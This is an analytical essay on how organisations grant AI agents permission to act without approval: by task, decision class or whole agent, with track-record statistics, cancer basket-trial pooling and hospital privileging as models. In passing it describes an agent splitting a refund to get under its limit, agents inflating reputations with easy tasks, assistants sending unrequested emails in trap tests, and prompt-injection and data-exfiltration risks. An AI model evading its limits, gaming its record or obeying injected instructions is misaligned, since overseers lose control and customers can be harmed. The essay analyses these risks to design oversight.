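# Giving AI Agents Permission to Act: by Task, by Decision Type or by Agent

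## The three units of permission and who proposes each

An AI agent consists of a language model, its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and can take actions as well as write text. For example, an agent can pay a refund, while a chatbot only explains how to get one. Beyond that, the word has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that the leading AI companies emphasize different things. OpenAI stresses that an agent works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, instead lists an agent's components in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, the protocols that connect them, and controls such as access limits and human approvals. This list is more useful for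 granting permissions, because a company can replace any one component while the agent keeps its name.

An agent's permission is what it may do without a person approving it first, even if someone reviews the log later. Between requiring approval for everything and requiring none, IMDA describes two intermediate levels, in which a person approves all significant steps, such as any payment, or only critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. An organisation saves little of the labour it hoped to save if it approves every action by hand, but if it requires no approval, it learns of mistakes from its customers. It therefore has to give the agent some permission, which it can grant for a single task, for a kind of decision, or to the agent as a whole.

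### Permission is separate from capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that its capability does not determine it. The paper sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Developers may require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a mediocre one run alone if its job is simple and narrow.

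In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil turn this idea into a review procedure. They score each system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Capability sets the highest level of permission a system can get, and reviewers lower that level until the risk is acceptable, if necessary to full human control. Two of the company's systems are allowed one level less than their capability would permit. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the repairs unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt the data downstream, so a person approves the consequential ones. The other only advises engineers on oil wells, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These cases show that a company can give a system less permission than it is capable of using,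 but Zheng and colleagues give no outcome figures for either, so it is unknown whether the restrictions prevented any harm.

Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent can have the ability and legitimate access to do something but still lack justification, because the evidence behind the original permission no longer fits current conditions.

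### A shop with twelve kinds of decision

Imagine an online shop whose customer-service agent handles messages from start to finish. Its work comes down to twelve kinds of decision.

| Decision class | What a mistake does |
|---|---|
| Answering a question | Misinforms a customer until someone corrects it |
| Refunding under $50 | Loses less than $50 |
| Refunding over $50 | Can lose hundreds of dollars |
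| Sending a replacement | Loses the goods and the postage |
| Accepting a late return | Leaves the shop with stock it may not resell |
| Issuing a discount code | Costs little, unless the code spreads |
| Cancelling an unshipped order | Makes the customer order again |
| Changing an address | Sends goods to the wrong place, or to a thief |
| Changing a login email | Can hand the account to an impostor |
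| Writing to the courier | Can reveal private details outside the shop |
| Handing a case to a person | Wastes staff time, or leaves an urgent case waiting |
| Closing an account | Wipes a history the shop may be unable to restore |

A decision class is a kind of action, defined by what the agent does, to what, within what limits and in what setting. A task is one piece of work handed to the agent, from request to result, and it can involve several classes. For example, a customer writes that her $35 parcel went to her old flat, and she wants her money back and her record corrected. Handling her message is one task, but it takes an answer, a small refund and a change of address, which belong to different classes.

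The shop defines its own classes. It could split small refunds into those for new customers and those for existing ones, and each class would then be more uniform and contain fewer cases. The unit of permission is whatever the shop decides to trust, whether that is a task, a class or an agent.

### Trusting the agent as a whole

The agent is the simplest unit to administer. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", which sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. A third party (a government institute, a nonprofit or a company) would issue it. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher, and the issuer would run its own private tests. To find the level, they suggest starting the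 agent on test tasks with no help and adding user involvement round by round until it passes a chosen threshold, with the least involvement it needs to pass determining its level.

A certificate at the "approver" level would cover all twelve of the shop's decision classes in one document, but it would certify how much the agent involves its user, not how often it refunds the right order. An agent at that level also has to get approval before consequential actions, so someone still has to sort out which decisions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

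Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* also attaches trust to the agent, but bases it on the agent's record at work. Each agent has a score from 0 to 100 for its last 50 actions, which combines accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%). The score determines which of four tiers of access the agent gets, from read-only to full access with an audit afterwards. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, whatever its test results. Promotion requires a high score across all 50 actions, while an agent is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum, whatever its overall score.

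Higher tiers open further types of action, but the agent reaches them through its overall score, not its record on each type. If 47 of the shop agent's last 50 actions were answers to questions, its score almost entirely reflects how well it answers questions, yet that score can give it permission to close accounts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

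Whether a single score misleads depends on transfer, which is how well performance on one decision class predicts performance on another. If transfer is high, the 47 answers give the shop evidence about closing accounts quickly and with little effort, but if it is low, they are nearly worthless for that purpose.

### Trusting it with one task

Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent no standing permission for high-stakes work. The agent would receive access just in time, only for the duration of the immediate task, and where appropriate only after a person or a third party has approved. When it passes part of the job to another agent, it would hand on only the access that part needs. The main reason is security. An attacker can trick a program that holds valid credentials into misusing them (the "confused deputy" problem), and an agent with no standing power to close accounts is a poor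 target for someone who wants one closed. The same framework gives standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse, so the proposal combines standing permission with task-by-task control.

The scheme requires someone to know in advance what a task will need. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the American standards agency NIST raises the open question of how to establish "least privilege", the rule that a system gets only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions.

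In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared methods of limiting an agent's permissions on 600 office tasks at an invented company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it required. Noyan measured how much unneeded access each method removed, compared with granting everything, and gave riskier permissions more weight. Limiting an agent to its department's role removed 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read the task description and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%. But in a test on 100 tasks, the model withheld at least one required permission from about 21 of them, about twice the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for real use. The 84.4% also counts wrongly withheld permissions as access removed, so it somewhat overstates the benefit.

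A deeper limit of task scoping is that a task happens once, so it has no track record. It would let the shop's agent refund that $35 order and change that one address, and nothing else, which caps the damage. But whether the agent should act without asking depends on how it handled similar requests before. To judge that, the shop has to look at a decision class or at the agent.

### Trusting it with a kind of decision

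*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that "trust attaches to skills, not to agents." Each skill sits at one of four levels. At "shadow" the agent drafts an action but never executes it; at "assist" a person approves each draft; at "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person spot-checks a fraction of its actions; at "full" it acts freely and auditors review its actions afterwards. In the same conversation, the shop could run answers at "full", small refunds at "autonomous-sampled" and account closures at "shadow". Refunds above a threshold would still need a person's approval, however well everything else went. Only a person may raise a skill's level, but an automatic controller may lower it after a severe lapse. The paper is a position paper with no trial, and it leaves open how outcomes should otherwise change a skill's level.

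*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, gives a rule for that step. It uses the correction rate, which is the share of outputs a person had to correct in a run of consecutive outputs for one skill. The skill moves up when the rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three runs earlier, and a person signs the promotion. If an automatic quality scorer exists, enough outputs must pass that as well. The system automatically demotes a skill when the rate climbs too high. Taken literally, the rule can never promote a skill that needed no corrections from the start, since its rate cannot fall below zero. Weber and Taneja worry more that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped looking, not that the agent is competent, so they recommend slipping known test cases into the reviewer's pile. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per arm and another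 model as judge, measured the quality of written output but not whether promoted skills went on to do well.

This unit is attractive because the record concerns the very decision the shop wants to delegate. However, the shop has to keep twelve records instead of one, and some of them take a long time to build. If it closes three accounts a week, 50 supervised closures take about four months. Other institutions accept a similar burden. Hospitals grant a surgeon privileges for particular procedures, and a pilot's type rating covers one type of aircraft. Some current agent products also let users set approvals by kind of action.

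Users may lean the same way. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Writing and sending an email to a professor hurt trust most (3.10 out of 5) and produced the strongest wish for approval (4.65). Checking coursework before submission had no such effect; the stakes were higher, but students could verify the result. Pochampally, An and Chen describe this as trust set per task. But the email task combined drafting with sending, and students regretted that the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the output a success. That looks more like trust set per decision class. The study also covers only what 20 students want, which may not be what keeps them safe.

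### Competence, disposition and consequence

"Trust" covers three things that may not belong to the same unit of permission. Competence is how often the agent gets a decision right when it is trying to. Disposition is what it tends to try to do, including whether it keeps to its instructions and limits. Consequence is the harm an error would cause. An agent that misreads the returns policy and refunds the wrong order lacks competence. An agent that knows its refund limit is $50 and splits an $80 refund in two to get under it has a disposition problem, which more skill would not fix.

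Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, separately scored something close to the first two units, task and decision type. They built a simulated world of businesses and people and gave assistants errands to complete, with traps that tempted them to do things the user had not agreed to. Given a one-sentence instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64% of the errands and committed violations in 43 of 174 trap runs. The team read the flagged runs by hand and judged 15 to be clear harms.

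The more telling comparison is of the team's own assistant, Fo, with and without its guardrails (checks that can hold a message before it is sent). Violations fell from 20 in 173 trap runs without guardrails to 10 in 172 with them. Completion barely changed, from 70% to 71%, so a company that looked only at completed work would have missed the difference. The transcripts show that with guardrails on, the assistant still decided to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrails stopped them. Olieslagers and colleagues have a commercial interest in Fo, which is a reason to discount its lead over rival systems, but less of a reason to doubt a comparison of Fo with itself.

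Consequence depends on the action. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter control where a failure would be severe or irreversible, so sending an email calls for more control than drafting one. Consequence therefore fits the decision class, and anyone could fill in the right-hand column of the shop's table without knowing which agent does the work. Disposition looks more like a property of the agent, since one model under one set of general instructions makes all twelve kinds of decision. If an agent dodges its limit on refunds, the shop has reason to worry about address changes too, though this is a presumption that needs testing. Competence is harder to assign to either the decision class or the agent, because the answer depends on how well skill at one kind of decision transfers to others.

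Two of the proposals already partly split the bundle. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety, so high accuracy cannot make up for poor safety. Larsen and Moghaddam require approval for the most serious actions, however good the agent's record is.

### When the agent changes

Every track record describes the agent as it was. If the shop moves to a newer model, rewrites the refund instructions or adds a tool, it no longer has the agent that the record describes. Feng and colleagues would void the certificate after any change to how the agent interacts with its user, with faster renewal for minor updates. In the AWS design, each change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers new tests, and one unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release. Shajari also counts changes outside the agent. If a trading agent was authorised for calm markets, that authorisation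 may no longer be justified in a crash, even if the agent's software is unchanged. Similarly, a wave of refund fraud before Christmas could mean that the shop's record on refunds no longer justifies the agent's permission.

Dividing trust by decision class only partly protects against this. A new tool for issuing refunds may put only two of the shop's twelve records in doubt, but a new model puts all twelve in doubt at once.

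## Statistical theory: what is gained and lost by pooling track records

After a change of model, the shop has no record it can rely on, so a member of staff again checks each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. The shop has to choose how many decisions in a row must be free of errors before the checking ends. It can keep one count for the whole agent, which grows quickly but can hide poor performance in one class of decision. Or it can keep twelve counts, one for each class, but most of them will stay too small to prove much.

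### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails each decision independently with probability p, the chance of N clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% when N reaches 299. An agent that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore produce 299 clean decisions in a row less than once in twenty attempts, so statisticians say that such a record puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For any other target failure rate p, the number of clean decisions needed is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, or roughly 3/p.

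Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this formula to the permissions of AI agents. They calculate that after ten clean approvals, a common threshold for releasing an agent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. This is an upper bound rather than a forecast. Someone who started with no idea of the failure rate would estimate a one in twelve chance, or about 8%, that the eleventh action fails.

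To show a failure rate below 1% in each of its twelve classes, the shop needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean decisions. If it has only 299, spread evenly, each class gets about 25, which is enough to show only that the class's failure rate is below about 11%. The 299 decisions are good evidence about the agent's average failure rate but weak evidence about its rate in any one class.

Even 3,588 clean decisions are too few if the shop wants to be 95% sure of all twelve classes at once, because each verdict adds its own risk of error. If every class failed 1% of the time, the shop would wrongly release at least one in 46% of cases. Holding that overall risk to 5% takes 546 clean decisions per class, or 6,552 in total.

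All these numbers assume no failures. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, one rejected action resets the count to zero. By their formula, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% needs 1,919 approvals on average to get 299 in a row, and an agent with a rate of 0.1% still needs about 349. The reset also weakens the guarantee, because an agent that can start again without limit will eventually get a clean run, however bad it is. The shop could instead fix a longer test in advance and allow one failure, which takes 473 decisions for the same 95% confidence.

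### Trials that count for less than one

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 30 refund requests and runs each one ten times, giving 300 results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains why these are not 300 independent trials. More runs per task reduce the noise within each task, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty that comes from tasks differing in difficulty. In the extreme case, where the agent always treats the same request the same way, the 300 results provide no more information than 30 would, so a record with no failures puts the failure rate below 9.5%, not below 1%.

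Real agents fall in between. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) ran 30 cases three times each under 24 combinations of model and surrounding software. The agents finished the job without exceeding their authorisation in 75.7% of single runs. If the runs were independent, with the same chance of success each time, 43% of the agent-and-case pairs would have succeeded all three times. In fact 63.6% did, so the failures cluster on particular cases. The shop therefore learns more about its agent from a hundred different customers than from the same customer a hundred times.

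Besides the risk that the reviewer has stopped looking, the review itself causes a problem. Taneja and Weber concede that the log measures how often the agent fails under review, while the shop needs to know how often it would fail without review. They know of no way to work out the second rate from the log alone.

### What a joint record hides

Suppose the shop decides that twelve counts are too slow and replaces them with a single count for all decisions. Changes of login email make up 2% of the agent's decisions, and it gets 10% of them wrong. It gets 0.2% of its other decisions wrong. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.2%, which is about 0.4%.

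In 300 decisions, about six will be changes of login email, the shop's worst class. The chance that all six go well is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The chance that the shop sees no failure in any class is about 30%. If so, it will correctly conclude that the agent's overall failure rate is below 1% and release it. At 10,000 decisions a month, the agent will mishandle 20 login changes, some of which may hand an account to an impostor.

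A joint failure rate also applies only to one particular mix of work. If news of a data breach leads more customers to change their login details, and such changes rise from 2% to 20% of decisions, the overall failure rate goes from 0.4% to 2.2%, although the agent is as good as before.

Medical researchers face the same imbalance. The SUMMIT cancer trial enrolled between 4 and 26 patients in each of ten groups. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* uses this trial to show that simple pooling misleads when a drug works better in some groups than in others, because the largest groups dominate the pooled figure and it fails to describe the individual groups. Answers to questions would dominate the shop's pooled figure in the same way.

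The shop can reduce this danger by choosing which decisions to test instead of taking them as they arrive. A class that fails 10% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. Testing 29 cases in each of the twelve classes takes 348 trials, only 49 more than the original 299. This catches classes that fail often, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 3% from one of 0.3%.

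### Partial pooling

Between twelve separate counts and a single one lies partial pooling, which estimates each class's failure rate from its own record and, in a measured proportion, from the records of the others. The usual version for counts of successes and failures is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each class has its own true failure rate, and that these rates scatter around a common average m along a beta distribution, a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1. Within a class, failures then occur like heads from a biased coin. For a class with s failures in n trials, the estimate is

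(A × m + s) / (A + n)

where A measures how tightly the classes cluster. The effect is the same as adding A imaginary trials, with failures at the average rate, to the class's real record. Statisticians therefore speak of a prior "worth" A trials. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size*, use a similar measure to make the amount of borrowing clear to people who are not statisticians.

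Say the agent has just started changing addresses and got 2 of its first 20 wrong, while its other classes average 1% failures.

| How much the other classes count | Estimated failure rate for address changes |
|---|---|
| Not at all (the raw rate) | 10% |
| As much as 5 trials | 8.2% |
| As much as 100 trials | 2.5% |

The data are identical in all three rows, but if the shop's limit is 5%, the agent passes only in the last row, so the decision depends on A. The shop can at least find the point at which the decision changes. Best, Price and colleagues (2021) call this a tipping point analysis in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*. Here the estimate falls to 5% once the prior is worth 25 trials. The shop then has to judge whether the other classes' records are as informative about address changes as 25 real address changes would be.

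In this model, A measures transfer. It is very large if transfer is complete and close to zero if there is none. A matters most for a class with no record. With an average failure rate of 1% and a prior worth 100 trials (A = 100), the chance that a new class fails more than 5% of the time is 0.6%. With the same average and a prior worth 5 trials (A = 5), the chance is about 5.5%.

AI developers have begun to use the model. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a system that tracks how reliable an agent's individual skills are, using the same formula with a prior fixed in advance. It calls the prior "a regularizer for sparse evidence, not a guarantee of better performance". The prior makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but pulls it towards a value that may be wrong for that skill.

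### Why twelve classes are too few to set the weight

In principle, A can be estimated from the data. The closer together the classes' true failure rates are, the larger A should be. The variance of these rates between classes equals m(1 − m)/(A + 1). With an average failure rate m of 1%, a prior worth 100 trials corresponds to a standard deviation between classes of about 1 percentage point, and a prior worth 5 trials to about 4 points.

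However, the shop only sees raw failure rates, which differ by luck as well as skill. Over twenty trials at a true failure rate of 1%, luck alone gives the raw rate a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. This is larger than the real spread the shop hopes to detect, so it has to subtract a large and uncertain amount of noise.

More trials per class would fix that, but the number of classes would still be a problem. The shop has one data point per class for measuring the spread between classes, and it has twelve classes. Even if it knew all twelve true rates exactly, and they followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for the variance would run from half the estimate to nearly three times it. With four classes, the top of the interval would be more than 40 times the bottom. The method is better suited to benchmarks, which have many tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a refined version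 of the beta-binomial model with five trials per task closely tracked results based on 80.

### Evidence from cancer trials

Cancer researchers have been testing these methods for more than a decade in basket trials, which give one drug to patients who have different types of cancer but share a genetic change. Each type forms a "basket", and some baskets are tiny. One trial planned for 13 patients per basket but found only seven with a rare thyroid cancer. Researchers have reason to expect similar results across baskets because the patients share the genetic change, much as the shop has reason to expect similar results across decisions because they share a model.

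That expectation sometimes fails. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) recounts that in the MyPathway study, the response to one drug combination differed greatly between tumour types with the same HER2 abnormality. In such cases, the Bayesian hierarchical model, the standard form of partial pooling, tends to pull the estimates too far towards the common average and make an ineffective treatment look effective.

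Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, simulated trials and found that the results contained too little information for a model to estimate how much to borrow across subgroups. They thought simple pooling might still be useful where there was a strong reason, independent of the trial, to expect the same effect in every subgroup.

*A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model* (Chu and Yuan, 2018) quantifies the problem using simulated trials with four tumour types and up to 30 patients in each. A response rate of 20% meant that the drug did not work. Chu and Yuan set every method to give 10% false positives when the drug worked in none of the tumour types, then varied which types it worked in.

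| Method | Chance of detecting the drug's effect in each type, when it works in all four | Chance of approving it for the one type where it fails, when it works in the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each type separately | about 72% | 10% |
| Standard hierarchical model | 97% | 55% |
| Chu and Yuan's calibrated model | about 81% | 12% |

The standard model works very well when all four tumour types are alike, but when one differs from the rest, the model is wrong about that type more than half the time. Chu and Yuan attribute this to the small number of types, which makes the spread between them hard to estimate however many patients each has. In their simulations, the model borrowed heavily whether or not the types were alike. Their own version uses a rule, fixed before the trial, that stops nearly all borrowing once the results differ enough. It is safer but loses most of the benefit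 of pooling, and its false positive rate still rose to 20% when the drug worked only moderately in the other three types.

Another remedy is to allow for the possibility that a group stands apart. In *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015) proposed a model that gives each group a prior chance, often 50%, of belonging with the others, and updates that chance as results come in. Consider a simplified version for the shop's address changes. If they belong with the other classes, the prior counts as much as 100 trials. If they stand alone, the prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Two failures in 20 are about twice as likely under the second assumption, so even odds become roughly two to one that address changes stand apart, and the combined estimate of their failure rate is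 10%. If all 20 had gone well, the chance that they belong with the others would have risen to about 95%, and the estimate would have been 1%. The other records therefore affect the estimate much less when the new class doesn't resemble them.

This helps, but it does not remove the false positives. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated five baskets of 13 patients. When the treatment worked in some baskets but not others, false positives reached 42.1% under the standard hierarchical model and 16.1% under the model of Neuenschwander and colleagues, against a target of 10%. They also ran 20,000 simulations with true response rates drawn at random. In these, the Neuenschwander model gave the correct result for all five baskets 63.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% when each basket was analysed separately.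 So borrowing produced more correct decisions overall, but also more wrong approvals in the baskets that differed from the rest. An organization that cares most about its overall accuracy would accept that trade-off, but one that worries about its most dangerous class might not.

A shop that gives an established agent a new kind of decision resembles a trial that adds a basket halfway through. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024), in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing*, compared ways of analysing the added basket and found that none was best in every scenario. Borrowing information from the existing baskets greatly improved the chance of detecting a real effect when the new basket resembled them, but analysing the new basket alone controlled errors better when it differed.

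Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026), in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, prove that this is unavoidable, because no design can have the highest power in every situation and also control false positives in every situation. They advise anyone who needs strict control in each group not to borrow. They also found that borrowing became less useful as the number of groups and patients increased. With eight or more groups and over 200 patients in total, the best settings for the design they studied involved no borrowing, since the other groups' data could "overwhelm" a group's own. This finding is relevant to the shop, which has twelve classes, but the figure of 200 should not be applied to it. The response rates in their main example are 20% and 50%, far from a 1% failure rate, and their design does not cap how much a group borrows.

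They also mention that, in many common situations, strict control of false positives rules out any gain in power from using historical data. This is relevant when the shop changes models and might want to carry over the old model's record at a discount.

Based on Freidlin and Korn's work, I think the shop cannot judge from twelve short records how far to pool them, so its reason for pooling has to come from outside those records. One possible source is data on many AI models. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, found a median correlation of 0.916 between models' scores in different exam subjects, though it was as low as 0.489 for some pairs of subjects.

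### The cost of an error sets the bar

So far every class has had the same 1% target, which makes little sense when a wrong answer costs a few dollars and a wrong refund can cost hundreds. Suppose the shop accepts an average loss of 50 cents per decision. If a wrong answer costs $5, the shop can tolerate a 10% failure rate, and 29 trials without a failure are enough. For a wrong $50 refund, the limit is 1%, which takes 299 trials. For a wrong $400 refund, it is 0.125%, which takes 2,396 trials. The classes that need the most trials are often rare, so the shop may have few decisions to test them on.

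Taneja and Weber suggest bands of this kind for coding agents, with a 10% tolerance for reading files and writing documentation, 5% for ordinary commands and 2% for changes to business logic. Thirteen of their 33 classes, including deleting a code repository and handling passwords, never qualify for release, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". People also make irreversible mistakes, so in principle an agent that makes fewer of them should qualify. If the shop's staff close the wrong account once in 500 times, an agent that does so once in 1,000 times would be an improvement. But demonstrating a rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 closures without an error, or 19 years at three a week, so this argument changes little in practice for rare and serious decisions.

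*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system that runs scientific computing jobs, already has different approval rules for different classes of action. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's working folders without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit. Its developers would lift that requirement for a class of actions, such as resubmitting repaired jobs, only if evidence showed that the agent performs them reliably without human correction.

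A low failure rate per decision can still add up to many failures. Taneja and Weber point out that at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unsupervised actions produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. If the shop can tolerate only one wrong address a quarter, it has to start from that limit and work out what failure rate per decision would meet it.

### Errors over many steps

Failures also accumulate within a single task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without an error 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.05% per step, and showing that for one kind of step takes 5,962 trials without a failure.

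The 82% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. With the same 1% failure rate at each step, the true figure can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same task, to 99%, if all errors fall in the same few tasks. An agent that misreads a customer's first message and then gets everything wrong belongs near the top of that range. The shop can't work out where its agent falls in the range from records kept by decision class. It would also have to count whole conversations, and 299 error-free conversations of a similar kind would put the failure rate per conversation below 1%, however many steps each contains.

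An agent's chance of completing a task also depends on whether it keeps its progress after an error. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines this for dangerous tasks, where the developer fears that the agent will succeed. Take a chain of five steps, each of which the agent manages one time in ten. If every failure sends it back to the start, it completes the chain in one run out of 100,000. If it keeps its progress, it needs about 50 attempts at individual steps on average. A developer who sees only failures in a few dozen full runs therefore can't conclude that the agent would fail in a long campaign with saved progress. In the shop, saved progress helps the agent correct its own mistakes, but it also helps a fraudster coax the agent towards a refund one message at a time.

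### Permissions that are harmless apart

Two decision classes can each have a perfect record and still be dangerous together. The shop's agent reads customers' order histories to answer questions, and it writes to the courier about lost parcels. Reading the histories is harmless if the data stay inside the shop, and so is writing to the courier if the messages contain nothing private. But an agent that may do both can send private data out of the shop.

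Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their own system, which judges one command at a time, cannot detect this kind of harm. One of their examples is an account run in a way that avoids detection, though each step is unremarkable. Another is an agent with far more access to private data than its purpose requires, though no single action looks excessive.

Counting clean trials is a poor defence here. Twelve classes form 66 pairs, so 299 clean trials of each pair would require 19,734 trials, without testing any combination of three. Counting also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but an attacker who hides instructions in a customer message can pick a case the shop never tried. Restricting the combination works better. The shop could let the agent send the courier only a form with an order number and a delivery address, or require approval for any outside message once the agent has opened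 a customer's history. Whoever writes such a rule has to consider everything the agent may do, even if the shop grants permissions one class at a time.

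## How medicine grants permission, to doctors and to prescribing AI

American hospitals faced the shop's problem long before AI agents existed. A surgeon who removes gallbladders well may be a poor choice to repair an artery, and nobody can watch every operation. Hospitals therefore make two separate decisions about each practitioner. In credentialing, the hospital checks the person's identity, training, licence and history to decide whether to trust them as a practitioner overall. In privileging, it decides which kinds of procedures to trust them to perform there.

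### How a surgeon gets permission to operate

When a general surgeon applies to a hospital where she has never worked, the hospital confirms her degree, specialty training and licence with the institutions that issued them. It also asks former colleagues about her and searches the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. If she has hidden a suspension, her application will probably fail however good her surgery is, which is the closest the process comes to checking her disposition.

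She also marks the privileges she wants on a list for her specialty, and other doctors judge whether her training and recent cases support each request. The rules for this step come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency whose conditions a hospital must meet to receive Medicare payments. Under CMS's *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004), a memo to the state agencies that inspect hospitals, the medical staff examines the applicant and makes a recommendation. The medical staff is the hospital's doctors and some other practitioners acting as a group. Only the governing body, which is legally responsible for the hospital, can grant a privilege. The hospital must then tell the departments concerned what the surgeon may do, which gives operating-room staff a chance to notice if she schedules something else.

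Her first cases get extra scrutiny, called "focused professional practice evaluation". An experienced surgeon may watch her operate, or reviewers may read the charts afterwards. The hospital chooses the method and the number of cases. In 2008 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, made this compulsory for every newly granted privilege, so even a surgeon with twenty years' experience goes through it again when she moves to another hospital. The AWS design treats new AI agents in much the same way.

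From then on, the hospital tracks routine data on her work, such as complications and unplanned returns to the operating room. A worrying pattern can lead to another focused evaluation, and the hospital can limit or revoke one privilege or all of them. CMS requires the hospital to report such restrictions to the authorities in accordance with the law, so that the surgeon's next employer can learn about them.

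### Long lists and core privileges

Hospitals used to list procedures one by one, and a surgical form could run to hundreds of lines. Few committees can weigh separate evidence for each line, and every new technique makes the list out of date. Many hospitals have therefore moved to core privileges, a single bundle of procedures that any properly trained member of the specialty should be able to perform. For a general surgeon, the bundle might include hernia repair and appendix or gallbladder removal. Anything new or unusually risky requires a special privilege with its own requirements. For example, a surgeon who wants to operate with a robot may first have to complete a course and a set number of supervised cases.

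Granting a core bundle means assuming that skill at some of its procedures carries over to the others. The hospital can assume this without relying on its own small records, because surgical training programmes teach the whole bundle. It is much less clear which of the shop agent's skills go together.

CMS allows hospitals to write a standard list of privileges for each category of practitioner, but each individual's ability to perform each item must be "assessed and not assumed". The evidence has to include the quality of the practitioner's specific work, patient outcomes, current practice, special training and adherence to the medical staff's rules. A licence or board certification is not enough by itself to justify any privilege. If the hospital finds that a surgeon cannot safely do one of the procedures, it has to change her list.

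The Joint Commission's *Privileging Process*, guidance last reviewed in 2022, applies the same principle to bundles, which it allows but does not require. A hospital that uses a bundle must still evaluate the applicant's competence in each activity, remove any in which the applicant is not competent, and tell everyone concerned exactly what it removed. Applicants must also have a way to decline parts of the bundle. For example, a surgeon who has not repaired a hernia in ten years could decline that procedure.

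Applied strictly, this rule cancels most of the labour savings of a bundle. But CMS sets no minimum number of cases for any privilege, so a committee can treat a completed residency and good references as its assessment of forty procedures. This is partial pooling, in which the committee uses judgement, not a set number, to decide how much evidence about one procedure counts towards another. Neither CMS nor the Joint Commission gives outcome data showing that this makes patients safer. A later section examines better evidence on that point, the records of surgeons who perform several operations.

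Privileges also depend on the hospital, which may grant them only for procedures that it performs and can support. A transplant surgeon gets no transplant privileges at a hospital without a transplant programme. The shop could apply the same rule to its agents. If it cannot restore a deleted account, it has a reason not to let any agent close accounts, even one that has never closed the wrong account.

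The shop could also copy the division between core and special privileges. Its credential check would cover the agent's model, instructions, tools and any history of exceeding limits. Answering questions, giving small refunds, sending replacements and cancelling orders might form the core, while changing a login email or closing an account would need separate evidence. Following CMS, the shop would still test the agent on every class of task in the core, and would remove replacements from it if the agent handled them badly.

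### Renewal, and doctors with too few cases

Privileges expire, and the 2004 memo required a new appraisal at least every 24 months. CMS's later guidance to inspectors recommends the same interval. In 2022 the Joint Commission extended its limit from two years to three, except where the law sets a shorter one.

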